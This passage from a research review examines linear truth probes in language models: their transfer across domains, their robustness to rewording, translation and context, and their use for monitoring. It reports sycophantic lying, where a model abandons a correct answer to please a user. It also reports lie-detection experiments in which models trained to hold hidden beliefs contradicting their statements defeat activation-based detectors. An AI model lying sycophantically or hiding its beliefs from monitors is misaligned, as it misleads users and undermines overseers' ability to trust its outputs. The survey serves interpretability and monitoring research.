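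Azizian and colleagues also measured the angles between their probes. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. Most pairs had a cosine below 0.5, which they call near-orthogonal, and pairs with a higher cosine tended to transfer better (correlation 0.59). *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports smaller cosines in five models of up to 8 billion parameters. No cosine between the directions for ARC-Challenge (a set of science questions), biology questions and TruthfulQA exceeded 0.31, and most were within 0.17 of zero.

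Some of these cosines are too large for the probes to be called orthogonal, since a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees. Two random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions, the size of Qwen's hidden states, usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero. Even a cosine of 0.2 therefore suggests that two probes have something in common, although that might be a quirk of the hidden states and not truth.

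### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that a model can have truth directions at every level of generality at once, from ones that work in all domains to ones that work in a few or only one. They tested this on five sets of statements, whose truth depended on definitions, empirical facts, logic, the content of a fictional work, or ethical judgment. A Gemini model wrote most of the statements and their false counterparts, and the researchers filtered them by hand.

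They added two sets about lying. For sycophantic lying, they asked the model science and mathematics questions with no other context, then asked again with a short biography of an expert user who favoured a particular answer. If the model dropped its first answer for the user's, they counted the new one as a lie. This happened in 8.5% of cases with Llama 3.3 70B, their main model. In the expectation-inverted set, the user asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. A *true* statement then counts as the lie, because it isn't what the user asked for.

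| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any one set | New examples from the same set | above 0.95 |
| Definitional statements | Empirical statements | 0.99 |
| Kinds of truth | Either kind of lying | about 0.55 |
| Sycophantic lying | Definitional statements | 0.60 |
| Expectation-inverted lying | Kinds of truth | about 0.28 |

Probes transferred well among all five kinds of truth, better than Levinstein and Herrmann's result would suggest, but almost completely failed to transfer to the two kinds of lying. The score of 0.28 is less surprising given that true statements in the expectation-inverted set were labelled as lies, so a probe that picked up on factual truth there would have learned it in reverse.

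A single probe trained on all the sets together then did well on every set, about as well as the best individual probes. Ying and colleagues take this as evidence that general directions exist even where probes trained on single sets fail to find them.

### Why the angle between two probes can mislead

Among the kinds of truth, probes often transferred almost perfectly even though their ordinary cosine was near zero. Ying and colleagues therefore replaced it with the Mahalanobis cosine similarity:

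cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / (√(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) · √(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B))

Here w_A and w_B are the weights of the two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states in the test set, which describes how much those states vary in each direction. Without Σ, the formula gives the ordinary cosine.

Suppose hidden states had only two uncorrelated coordinates, with variances of 100 and 1, and the two probes had weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). The ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so the probes seem to point in nearly opposite directions. Weighting by the covariance Σ changes the cosine to (100 − 9)/(100 + 9), or about 0.83. The probes' weights differ only on the coordinate that hardly varies, so the probes give most hidden states similar scores.

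Because a probe's score is a weighted sum of the hidden state, the Mahalanobis cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. The correction matters in Llama 70B because its hidden states have 8,192 coordinates but the data had an effective dimensionality below 100, so most of what the ordinary cosine compares is noise. Across pairs of sets, the Mahalanobis cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

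That 98% is a little less impressive given what the formula measures. If a probe trained on a set separates true from false on that set, any other probe whose scores there correlate closely with it must do so too. We also can't use the formula to predict a failure in advance, because it needs a probe already trained with labels from the new domain. But it shows that near-right angles, such as those in *Correctness Is a Direction*, are poor evidence of separate representations. The drops in AUROC that Azizian and colleagues measured don't depend on angles, so they still need explaining.

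### What transfer and joint training can prove

A model can have a general representation of truth even if a probe trained on one kind of statement fails on another. In layer 12 of Llama 3 8B, for example, a probe trained on affirmative statements fails on negated ones, yet the general truth direction t_G separates true from false statements of both kinds. A probe trained on one domain learns whatever separates true from false statements in that domain, and a feature that works only there, such as association, may separate them as well as a general one.

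The success of a probe trained on several domains together doesn't establish that the model has a general notion of truth either. Suppose truth lies along a direction a in one domain and b in another, a and b are at right angles, and statements in each domain don't vary along the other's direction. A probe pointing along a + b would then work in both domains, even though the model had two unrelated features. Azizian and colleagues found something close to this. A probe trained on all seven of their tasks did only slightly worse than task-specific probes, but the sum of the seven task-specific probes did about as well as the joint one.

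A better test is to leave an entire domain out of training. Ying and colleagues held back examples but trained their joint probe on every domain, so the probe could still be a sum of local features. Azizian and colleagues did leave tasks out, and their probes did much worse. But Ying and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Liu and colleagues that probes trained on more than 40 varied datasets transferred robustly to new tasks, while those trained on one lost about 25% in accuracy.

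Because of the expectation-inverted set, a joint probe has to label a true statement honest after an ordinary prompt and dishonest after a request for lies, so it can't rely on factual truth alone. It needs a feature that depends on both the statement and the instruction, just as t_P depends on both truth and negation. The resulting general direction may therefore reflect whether the output suits the request more than whether it is true.

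Ying and colleagues tested how far the representations overlap by erasing from the hidden states everything that a linear probe could use to recognise one kind of truth, then training new probes on what remained. The new probes still worked in their own domains, but each now transferred to some domains and failed on others. If all the domains had shared one direction, removing it should have damaged every probe, and if each had used only its own, the removal shouldn't have affected transfer between the others. When they fitted a simple model of overlapping subspaces to these results, it gave the most weight to directions shared by three to six domains. The directions that worked in only one domain are harder to interpret, because some may reflect patterns in how the Gemini model wrote the false statements, a risk that Ying and colleagues acknowledge.

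Lie detection shows why the left-out domain matters. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested detectors on 31 open models, with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, that had been prompted to lie. Detection worked better on more capable models. But every detector that used activations or output probabilities did much worse on 13 models trained to have hidden beliefs that contradicted their statements. A judge that read these models' written reasoning still reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had used that reasoning to verify the beliefs.

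### Counting, arithmetic and instructions

Most of this work used statements that a model can check by recalling a fact. Poulis and colleagues also used statements that take several steps to check.

| Task | What the model has to check |
|---|---|
| F0 | Paris is in France |
| F1 | Paris is not in Australia |
| F2 | Two such facts joined by "and" |
| F3 | Exactly two of two listed cities are in France |
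| F4 | Exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany |
| F5 | Counts for two countries in a list of six cities |
| A1 | 37 + 15 = 52 |
| A2 | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 |
| A3 | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 |

Probes for F0 to F3 were almost perfect by the early or middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B, while those for F4, F5 and the arithmetic tasks improved only in later layers. On F4, a probe trained on F4 reached only about 0.82, and one trained on F3 scored 0.57. Probes did worse once the list had three cities. With two, the model can check that both are in the country without counting, which is probably why F3 behaved like F2. In arithmetic, probes did well with one operation and poorly with two or three, and a probe trained on A2 scored below 0.65 on A3.

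The F4 results are evidence of a real failure of transfer, because a probe trained on F4 found information that the F3 probe missed. The weak results on A2 and A3 may instead have arisen because the models couldn't do the sums. Poulis and colleagues didn't check whether they could, and the false answers were within 10 of the right ones. A small model that hasn't worked out the result has no truth value to represent, and a probe with only two labels can't mark the statement as undecided. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) proposes probes with more than two classes. The harder statements in F4 and F5 were also longer, so length may account for part of the decline.

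Asking the model to judge the statement changed the results too. Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For simple facts, the truth directions found with this instruction were almost at right angles to those found without it. Ordinary cosines deserve some suspicion as a measure of this, but probes trained without the instruction also did much worse in certain layers when it was added. However, the instruction improved transfer from arithmetic to simple facts. Average AUROC on F0 to F2 rose from 0.96 to 1 for a probe trained on A1, and from a weak score to 0.96 for one trained on A2.

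Replacing the question with a nonsense sentence of the same length also shifted the directions, though less, and didn't improve transfer. Keeping the question but dropping "Answer:" left the directions close to the original ones. Perhaps a model about to answer "yes" or "no" already encodes that word in its hidden state, and the probe detects it. That would explain why such different tasks came to look alike. Poulis and colleagues did not analyse the models' answers, so their results can't confirm or rule this out. They tested four models with between 2 and 9 billion parameters.

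### Base models and assistants

Post-training seems to account for some of the difference between how models represent truth and how they represent sycophantic lying. Ying and colleagues trained probes on four of their five kinds of truth, leaving out the ethical one, and tested them on sycophantic lying in base models and in the assistants made from them. The AUROC was lower in the assistants, falling from 0.74 to 0.62 for Llama 70B and from 0.74 to 0.59 for Llama 8B. The probe directions for truth and for sycophancy were also less similar in the assistants.

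In two Qwen models, the directions moved apart only when Ying and colleagues used stronger regularisation, a penalty that keeps a probe's weights small. The size of the effect therefore depends partly on how the researcher fits the probe. Even 0.74 is too low for a useful detector. Ying and colleagues suggest that this shift may explain why assistants flatter users more than base models do, but they only compared models before and after training. They did not test whether changing the geometry changes the flattery.

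### Which directions affect the answer?

They did run such an intervention on factual recall, adding truth directions at layer 15 of Llama 8B while the model answered 1,024 factual questions. For each question, they measured the ratio of the correct answer's probability to that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. On average, directions specific to one domain raised this ratio by about 5% (0.05 in log terms), while the general direction lowered it by about 7% (0.07 in log terms).

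These effects were small and were largest where the model already strongly favoured the right answer. Where it favoured the wrong one, steering did almost nothing. The helpful directions mainly made the wrong answer less probable, while the general direction made both answers more probable, especially the wrong one. Ying and colleagues think this is because the general direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy, which fits their finding that the direction specific to sycophancy did more harm than the general one.

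Marks and Tegmark, by contrast, could use their truth direction to make Llama 2 treat false statements almost as if they were true. But they asked the model to label a finished statement "TRUE" or "FALSE", while Ying and colleagues asked it questions that required recalling a fact. A general truth direction could easily affect how a model judges a statement and have little effect on how it recalls a fact. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be only a sum of local ones, readable by a probe but not used by the model. If so, it would be useful for monitoring a model but of little help in making it more accurate.

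## Do the representations survive a change of wording?

Moving a probe to a new subject or task changes the facts as well as the words. A stricter test keeps the fact and changes only the wording, and models often fail it. Yu and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly and had a second model reword them. They counted a wrong answer as a failure only if a judge model accepted that the rewording had the same meaning. A single rewording made Llama 3.1 8B fail in 23% to 55% of cases, depending on the question set and the rewording model. GPT-5, the strongest model they tested, failed in 4.5% to 9.9% of cases after one rewording, and it failed on at least one of five rewordings for 12% to 26% of questions. Ordinary users would probably see lower rates, because they had trained the rewording model to cause errors. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou and colleagues (2026) report that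 prompt changes can account for up to half of the variance in a model's performance.

These results concern only the models' answers. To find out whether the representation changes too, researchers have to look at the hidden states of the reworded text.

### Training new probes on altered text

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) did this for ten open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, from the OLMo, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma-3 families. All but one were post-trained. The simplest statements came from Azaria and Mitchell's true–false set. The rest were multiple-choice questions from MMLU, OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA, each joined to one of its candidate answers.

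They then used programs to alter the statements. One made between one and five typing errors in each statement, and another inserted stray punctuation as often as every five characters. Others negated the statement, inverted its word order like Yoda from *Star Wars*, or translated it into French or Spanish.

For each altered version, Haller and colleagues trained new probes on some of the statements and tested them on others. Unlike the old probe that Levinstein and Herrmann applied to negated statements, a new probe can detect a representation that has only moved to another direction. A new probe's failure is therefore better evidence that the representation itself has degraded.

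One probe was linear and the other was a small neural network, and both read the hidden state of the statement's last token. As a third measure, Haller and colleagues showed the model six worked examples, asked it whether the statement was correct, and compared the probabilities of its two possible answers.

They expected the damage to grow as a statement became less like the model's training data. Most developers don't publish that data, so they used perplexity to estimate the distance:

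PPL(u) = exp{ −(1/N) Σᵢ log p(uᵢ | u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁) }

Here u is a text of N tokens, and p is the probability the model gave each token after seeing the earlier ones. If three tokens had probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity would be 4, as if the model had faced four equally likely choices each time. Because OLMo's training corpus is public, Haller and colleagues could check the estimate for that model by counting how often short runs of tokens from the statements appeared in the corpus. Across versions of the true–false set, perplexity and the logarithm of the average count had a correlation of −0.69, so perplexity accounted for about half of the variation in this measure of familiarity.

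On the unaltered true–false statements, all three measures had an AUROC of at least 0.96 for Llama 3.1 8B. The AUROC fell as perplexity rose, and Haller and colleagues measured how fast it fell by the slope of a line fitted across the different versions of the statements. The slopes were −0.43 and −0.46 for the two probes (the paper's text and tables disagree about which slope belongs to which probe) and −0.64 for the model's own answers.

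| Model | Slope, non-linear probe | Slope, model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B | −0.07 | −0.08 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.17 | −0.19 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.71 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.45 | −0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −0.37 |
| OLMo-2 7B | −0.68 | −0.70 |
| OLMo-2 13B | −0.62 | −0.70 |
| OLMo 7B, base | −1.45 | −0.07 |
| OLMo 7B, post-trained | −1.37 | −0.54 |

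The probe's slope was negative in every model. In OLMo 7B it was almost the same before and after post-training, so post-training doesn't seem to be the cause, at least in that model.

### Where familiarity fails as an explanation

Typing errors, punctuation and inverted word order fit the expected pattern in Llama 3.1 8B. The more they raised perplexity, the more AUROC fell.

Negation changed neither perplexity nor the AUROC of the internal probes, but it made the model's own answers noticeably less accurate. This fits Bürger and colleagues' account, since a probe trained on negated statements can learn the direction that separates true ones from false ones. The earlier probes failed on "not" because they did not transfer to negated statements.

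Translation contradicted the familiarity explanation. It barely changed perplexity but lowered AUROC more than the other alterations did. Perplexity may be a poor measure of familiarity here, because a French sentence can be easy to predict word by word even if the model rarely saw that fact in French.

Haller and colleagues also used the non-linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B to compare topics within MMLU, a collection of exam questions on 57 subjects. Several topics that began with low perplexity had the steepest slopes, although they should have had flatter ones if familiarity protected a representation.

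| Topic | AUROC, unaltered | Slope | Perplexity, unaltered | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-school world history | 0.83 | −2.04 | 8.5 | 238 |
| High-school US history | 0.81 | −1.80 | 6.3 | 215 |
| Marketing | 0.91 | −0.79 | 15.4 | 27 |
| Sociology | 0.80 | −0.57 | 16.0 | 22 |
| Electrical engineering | 0.64 | −0.20 | 19.3 | 19 |
| Virology | 0.59 | −0.05 | 15.2 | 22 |

From this, Haller and colleagues suggest that adding more training text on a topic may do little for robustness. The comparison is too confounded to give that claim much support. The history questions are about ten times as long as the sociology ones, and later tokens in a long passage are easier to predict, so the low perplexity of the history questions may reflect their length more than how well the training text covers history. Virology looks robust mainly because the probe could barely separate true from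 false at the start. Marketing and sociology are better examples of robust topics, since the probe's performance on them started high and fell slowly.

The representations were no more stable when the model knew the answer. On MMLU questions that Llama 3.1 8B had answered correctly in their original form, the non-linear probe started with a higher AUROC but had a slope of −0.67, compared with −0.53 for all the questions. For the model's own judgments, the slopes were −0.67 and −0.59. Haller and colleagues conclude that brittle knowledge probably contributes to brittle benchmark scores. To establish that, they would also need to check whether the model still answered the altered questions correctly, and whether its errors were on the questions whose representations had degraded.

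### How much do the slopes prove?

The slopes are hard to compare between models. Haller and colleagues call them standardised, but with a single predictor a fully standardised slope equals the correlation, which can't go below −1, and Llama 70B has slopes of −1.53 on the true–false set and −5.30 on MMLU. For Llama 8B, the slope of the non-linear probe on MMLU also differs between analyses. It is −1.76 in one that used 11 topics and −0.53 in the comparison with correctly answered questions.

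If the slopes depend on the units of perplexity, a model can look brittle because its perplexity changes little. For example, the same edits might reduce the AUROC of two models from 0.96 to 0.76 while raising perplexity from 20 to 60 in one and from 10 to 20 in the other. The second model's slope would be four times as steep, even though AUROC fell equally in both. Larger models usually have lower perplexity, so this could account for some of the 70B model's apparent fragility.

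The evidence that scale makes representations more brittle is weak in any case, because it comes from that one model. Among the smaller Llama models the probe's slope was, if anything, flatter in the larger ones, and in OLMo-2 it hardly changed between 7B and 13B. The slope for the model's own answers did get flatter with scale, from −0.71 at 3B to −0.64 at 8B and −0.37 at 70B. (Haller and colleagues left the 1B model out of this comparison because its AUROC started at only 0.59 and had little room to fall.)

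Comparing the probe with the 70B model's own answers avoids the problem with units, since both slopes use the same perplexities. The probe's performance declined about four times as fast. The model could therefore still tell many of the altered statements apart after the probe no longer could, so the information it needed was not lost. That information may have been at another token or layer, or the model may have worked it out only when asked.

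The choice of layers makes this more likely. Haller and colleagues tested layers 16, 20, 24 and 28, plus the eighth from last and the last, and kept whichever worked best on unaltered text. In a model with 32 layers, that covers the upper half fairly well. Llama 70B has 80 layers, so they tested nothing between layer 28 and the eighth from last. The model might also need more layers to decipher damaged text, in which case the layer that works best on unaltered text would be too early. Poulis and colleagues argue that judging how well truth directions generalise requires probing at many layers.

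Reading only the last token has a similar drawback. Inverted word order changes which word comes last, and stray punctuation can put a comma there. The model may still represent whether the statement is true a few tokens earlier.

The edits may remove some of the lost information from the text itself. A single typing error can turn "Iran" into "Iraq", which can make a true statement false while its label stays "true". No representation could be robust to that. Even a careful reader would make some mistakes with punctuation every five characters, so a fair standard would be how well people judge the same statements. Haller and colleagues acknowledge that such edits are artificial and say they used them to move statements away from the training data, not to imitate real users.

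The flat slopes for Gemma-3 are poor evidence that it has a more stable representation. Gemma-3 4B, at −0.07, seems to be the exception to the general decline, but the linear probe's slope for this model was 0.00 on all four datasets, with a standard error of 0.00. The same probe gave zero slopes on three of the four datasets for Gemma-3 12B. A probe that had learned nothing would also give zero slopes, because its AUROC would stay near 0.5 however the text changed.

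These objections leave a narrower finding intact. In most of the models, superficial edits make a probe worse at reading truth from the end of a bare statement, at the layer where it did best on unedited statements. There doesn't yet seem to be a direct replication that varies the layer and token.

### The same claim in another language

Later results on translation are much more favourable. *Fair Fact-Checking* (Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight post-trained models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on 1,500 claims in English and seven other languages, including Arabic, Chinese and Turkish. Linear probes had an average AUROC of 0.935 in English and 0.910 in the other languages. The average for the models' own verdicts fell further, from 0.870 to 0.823.

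Some large failures are not visible in the averages. In Arabic, Llama 3B's verdicts had an AUROC of 0.523, barely better than guessing, but a probe on the same model's hidden states reached 0.871. The hidden states evidently still contained most of the information the model needed to judge the claims.

It isn't certain why translation did so little damage here and so much in Haller and colleagues' experiment. Ahmad and colleagues chose layers separately for each language, and their translations took the names of people and places from Wikidata, which should avoid some machine translation errors. They also asked the model for a verdict and probed it just before it answered. That may be the most important difference, because in Llama 70B the model's own answers held up much better than the probe. A probe in that position could be detecting the answer the model is about to give, but this can't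 explain the Arabic result, where the model's answers were nearly worthless and the probe still worked.

Ahmad and colleagues suspected that the representation had kept its structure but changed its orientation. Suppose true and false claims separate from left to right in English and from top to bottom in Arabic. Later layers that have learned to read only left and right will get nothing from the Arabic hidden states. The remedy is to shift and rotate them:

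h ← (h − μ_other) R + μ_English

Here the two μ terms are the average hidden states in each language, and R is a rotation (or reflection) fitted to 750 claims that exist in both. This transformation preserves every distance between hidden states, so it can't add or remove information about which claims are true. The researchers applied the transformation at up to three layers and used labelled claims only to choose those layers.

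The correct rotation raised the average AUROC of the verdicts outside English from 0.820 to 0.853, and for Llama 3B in Arabic it raised the AUROC from 0.523 to 0.841. A random rotation of similar size cut the average to 0.658, and a rotation fitted to wrongly paired claims cut it to 0.621. This is stronger evidence than a probe can give, because the model's own later layers could use the information once it was in the English orientation. The rotation can't repair the smaller loss that the probes found.

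*Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (Singh, 2026) examined Hinglish, which mixes Hindi and English within a sentence. Probes trained on clean Hindi or English transferred to Hinglish with an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.99 in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The probes were tested on whether an answer matched a given passage, not whether it was true in the world. Singh made the Hinglish by replacing some Hindi content words with English ones from a dictionary, and graded answers by how many words they shared with the expected answer. By this measure, under 1% of Mistral 7B's 2,242 Hinglish answers were faithful. The grading may have rejected correct answers given in the other language, and the probe may then have detected which language the answer was in, so the high scores are weak evidence that the signal survives code-mixing.

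*Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2026) describes attempts to extract all of a model's knowledge about a subject. It reports that the results were robust to changes in random seed and temperature, but less robust to changes in language.

### Rewording in ordinary English

Typing errors and translation are borderline cases of a change of wording. There is less evidence about ordinary paraphrases, and the results conflict.

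*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports results for models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters that researchers had fine-tuned on wrong answers. An honesty direction found with the original TruthfulQA questions had an AUROC of at least 0.9997 on questions in that form, but only 0.52 to 0.59 on reworded ones. Replacing individual words did about as much damage as restructuring the sentence or translating it into another language and back. If the cause were distance from familiar text, the milder changes should have done less damage. The direction may instead have depended on something specific to the original questions, which would also explain its suspiciously high score on them. The researchers didn't train a new direction on the reworded questions, so their result shows only that the original one transferred poorly.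 A rotation like the one between English and Arabic could have caused this without any loss of information.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026), by contrast, reports that a Qwen2-7B probe trained on original TruthfulQA answers had an AUROC of 0.926 on reworded answers to questions it had never seen. But the rewordings only added an opening such as "To be precise" or "In other words" to the original answer, so a probe could pass this test and still fail on a real paraphrase.

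The missing experiment is to train new probes on natural paraphrases and check whether they fail on the questions the model now gets wrong. Haller and colleagues considered natural reformulations but found it hard to automate ones that were unusual enough but kept the meaning. Yu and colleagues' rewording model may make this practical, since a judge accepted 87% of its TruthfulQA paraphrases as equivalent and most differed greatly from one another.

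## Do the representations survive a change of context?

Xu and colleagues made a model much less accurate by changing the text before a question while keeping the question's exact wording. The model's answers alone couldn't show whether its representation of the facts had changed too. Finding out requires comparing its hidden states before and after the context changes.

### Conversations that invert the truth direction

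Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, did this mainly with Gemma 3 27B, a post-trained open model from Google. They used yes-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", balanced so that a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting the word "yes". They ran each question through the model twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and saved the hidden state at that final word. This let them see how the model represents both answers, including the one it would never give. They then trained a linear probe to score factual answers above non-factual ones, and summarised its performance as a margin:

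margin = Σᵢ [φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻)]

Here φ is the probe's score, aᵢ⁺ is the factual answer to question qᵢ, and aᵢ⁻ is the other answer. If the factual answer scores 2 and the other scores −1, the question adds 3 to the margin. If the scores are swapped, it adds −3. A margin near zero usually means the probe doesn't separate the answers. A strongly negative margin means the probe still separates them but scores the factual answer lower.

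Such a probe can easily mislead. In one test, the prompt said it was "opposite day", told the model to give the opposite of every real answer, and included two examples. By the third turn, the margin on science questions outside the training set was negative. The probe had probably learned to detect the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally also the true one. A direction for ethical and unethical answers inverted in the same way, and both results also appeared in Qwen3 14B.

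Lampinen and colleagues therefore refitted the direction, adding opposite-day versions of the questions to the training set but still labelling them by what is actually true. The new direction had to separate true from false whether or not the model was meant to answer truthfully.

They then tested it on two longer conversations. In one, taken from earlier research, a user and a chatbot discuss whether the chatbot is conscious. In the other, a chatbot explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. Gemma had written neither conversation, but the researchers presented the chatbot's lines as Gemma's own and asked their questions at different points in each.

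General science questions roughly kept their margin throughout both conversations. For questions on the topic of the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences), the margin went from positive to negative. Gemma's own answers changed in much the same way:

| Questions about | No conversation | Opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
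|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% correct | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | not tested | 0% |

The consciousness result depends on treating a denial of conscious experience as the factual answer, which some philosophers would dispute. The chakras result is better evidence because it is much clearer which answers are wrong.

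The inversion also appeared when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation. It was fairly consistent across layers from about a third of the way through the model, so the result doesn't depend on picking one particular layer. The inversion was weaker in Gemma 3 12B, and the 4B model hardly changed. Larger models may adapt more readily to a conversation, or the 4B model may be poor at following one.

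### Is the model playing a role?

Lampinen and colleagues think the representations change because the model is playing a role, and some of their other tests support this. In one script, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the margin swung back and forth as Gemma took each side. They also added a final exchange to the chakras conversation, in which the user revealed that the conversation had been an evaluation and the chatbot criticised its earlier replies. The margin on the chakras questions then moved substantially back towards the factual side, but didn't fully recover.

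Fiction had a much weaker effect. The representations barely changed after a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, which the prompt presented as the model's own work. A story about a chatbot with Gemma's name becoming conscious changed them somewhat more, but far less than the conversation about consciousness. Reading false claims is evidently not enough to invert the direction. This comparison is stronger evidence for role-play than the argument script is, because a listener who agreed with whoever spoke last would also swing back and forth during the script. But the comparison rests on only two stories and a few conversations.

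The role-play interpretation also fits Joshi and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, in which small transformers computed both a true and a false answer and gave the one that matched the simulated author. If Gemma does something similar, its hidden states may still contain the ordinary truth about chakras while it plays the role of a guru.

Even though the margin inverted, the hidden states could still contain a direction that keeps marking the chakras claims as false. On opposite day, the first direction inverted, but the same hidden states contained another that did not. Finding such a direction for the chakras claims would require training a probe on many role-played conversations, labelled by what is actually true, and testing it on a conversation left out of training. Lampinen and colleagues trained their probes only on questions with no conversation and on opposite-day prompts.

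*How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compares truth directions with and without context before a statement, and reports consistent changes in their angle and relative length, with the changes varying by layer. A probe fitted without context could therefore fail because the direction has rotated, as it seemed to between English and Arabic. A single rotation wouldn't easily explain Gemma's results, though, because the chakras questions inverted while the general science questions in the same conversation did not.

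*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) applies truth probes to falsehoods that people of an earlier era believed. A second probe, trained to separate these falsehoods from claims that were false even by that era's standards, was almost at right angles to the truth probe. We would expect this if the model represented what a character would endorse separately from what is true. However, Ying and colleagues' results show that near-right angles are weak evidence of separate representations, and the role-playing paper warns that its truth probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

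Lampinen and colleagues also found that steering can have opposite effects at different points in a conversation. They fitted a different direction to the token just before the answer, to predict whether the answer should be "yes". With no preceding conversation, adding this direction pushed Gemma towards "yes". After the chakras conversation, adding it pushed the model towards "no" on questions about chakras. The effect did not reverse in the consciousness conversation, so a steering method that works in one long conversation may not work in another. These results also don't show whether the truth direction itself influences the answer, because in the main experiments the researchers measured that direction only after the answer was in the text.

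### Facts that models stop affirming

A model may also stop affirming a fact even when no conversation cues it to play a role. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) put 100 statements about things that don't exist before a question about a real fact. They tested 21 open models, both base and post-trained, with about 3 to 72 billion parameters, on city locations, drug uses and word definitions.

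Some of the statements came from existing fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean". Others used names that a program made up, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". One set of made-up names copied the letter patterns of real names and another copied those of fictional names, so spelling is less likely to explain any difference. Dies and colleagues also checked that the made-up statements were less familiar to the models. For the city statements, the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B gave the key words an average probability of about 0.24 when the statement was true, 0.17 when it came from fiction and 0.02 when it was made up.

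The models had to classify each real fact as true, false or neither. Dies and colleagues then calculated a retraction rate:

ρ = |B₀ \ B₁| / |B₀|

Here B₀ is the set of true statements that a model called true with no text before them, and B₁ is the set it called true after the added statements. The numerator counts the statements in B₀ but not in B₁. If a model first calls 80 true statements true and later calls only 44 of those 80 true, its retraction rate is 36/80, or 45%. Statements that it calls true only the second time don't reduce the rate.

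| Statements in front of the question | Median retraction rate, cities | Median retraction rate, definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Made up, spelled like real names | 51% | 49% |
| Made up, spelled like fictional names | 53% | 67% |
| From fiction | 27% | 34% |
| From fiction, and true within it | 17% | 29% |

The difference between made-up and fictional statements was smaller for drugs. The overall pattern was similar when Dies and colleagues used only 20 or 50 statements, and when their baseline was a prompt that began with true statements instead of an empty prompt. The content of the added text therefore seems to matter more than its length.

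These effects are large, but they include answers of "neither", which count as retractions even though they don't deny the statement. After a hundred sentences about places like Norminsk, a model might reasonably infer that it was being tested on meaningless statements, for which "neither" was often the right answer. Separate rates for "false" and "neither" would show how much of the effect comes from this. The role-play interpretation explains these results less well than it explains Lampinen and colleagues', because a model that had simply entered a fictional world should have reacted at least as strongly to Bikini Bottom.

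The retracted facts were often obscure or ambiguous. Typical examples involved rare words such as "nard" and "ptomaine", or the city of Lima, Ohio, which shares its name with a much larger city. Dies and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to suggest these themes, which they present as exploratory. The themes fit the idea that a model's answer is easier to change when it was only slightly more likely than the alternatives.

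Dies and colleagues also ran a version of the experiment with probes, without putting any text in front of the facts. They relabelled the fictional or made-up statements as "true", retrained the probe, and counted how many real truths it now rejected. Retraction rates were much lower in this version, with medians below 2% for cities, 4% for drugs and 8% for definitions. Because the hidden states of those truths were the same throughout, the rates measure how close the categories lie to one another. They don't show that the models' representations stayed stable in new contexts while their answers changed.

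The probe results also give little support to the idea that familiarity matters. For cities, relabelling the fictional statements caused 271 retractions across all the models, compared with 97 and 112 for the two made-up sets. For drugs, relabelling the made-up sets caused 384 and 396 retractions, but relabelling meaningless random vectors caused 389. With a difference-of-means probe, relabelling the random vectors caused most of the true word definitions to be retracted. Dies and colleagues attribute this to the probe rather than the models, which is almost certainly right.

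### Opinions that shift over long contexts

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, tested larger commercial models but measured only their answers and actions. They questioned each model before and after it debated another model, received persuasive messages from one, or read a long text. After debates about moral dilemmas and whether to answer potentially unsafe requests, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet in 24.9%. When the other model tried to persuade them with relevant information, the figures were 72.7% and 27.2%.

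Reading had smaller effects. Geng and colleagues gave models texts of up to 80,000 words by or about conservative and progressive figures, then asked 51 questions about political issues such as gun control. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers and GPT-5 changed 13.5%, generally towards the politics of the text. In a smaller test, the researchers blanked out the 200 sentences most similar in meaning to each survey topic, but conservative texts still changed Grok 4's answers in 90% of cases. They conclude that a text's general framing matters more than any specific information. The result would also make sense if the model were picking up the author's point of view and continuing from it. However, they acknowledge that similarity of meaning doesn't capture deeper kinds of relevance, so some relevant sentences may have remained.

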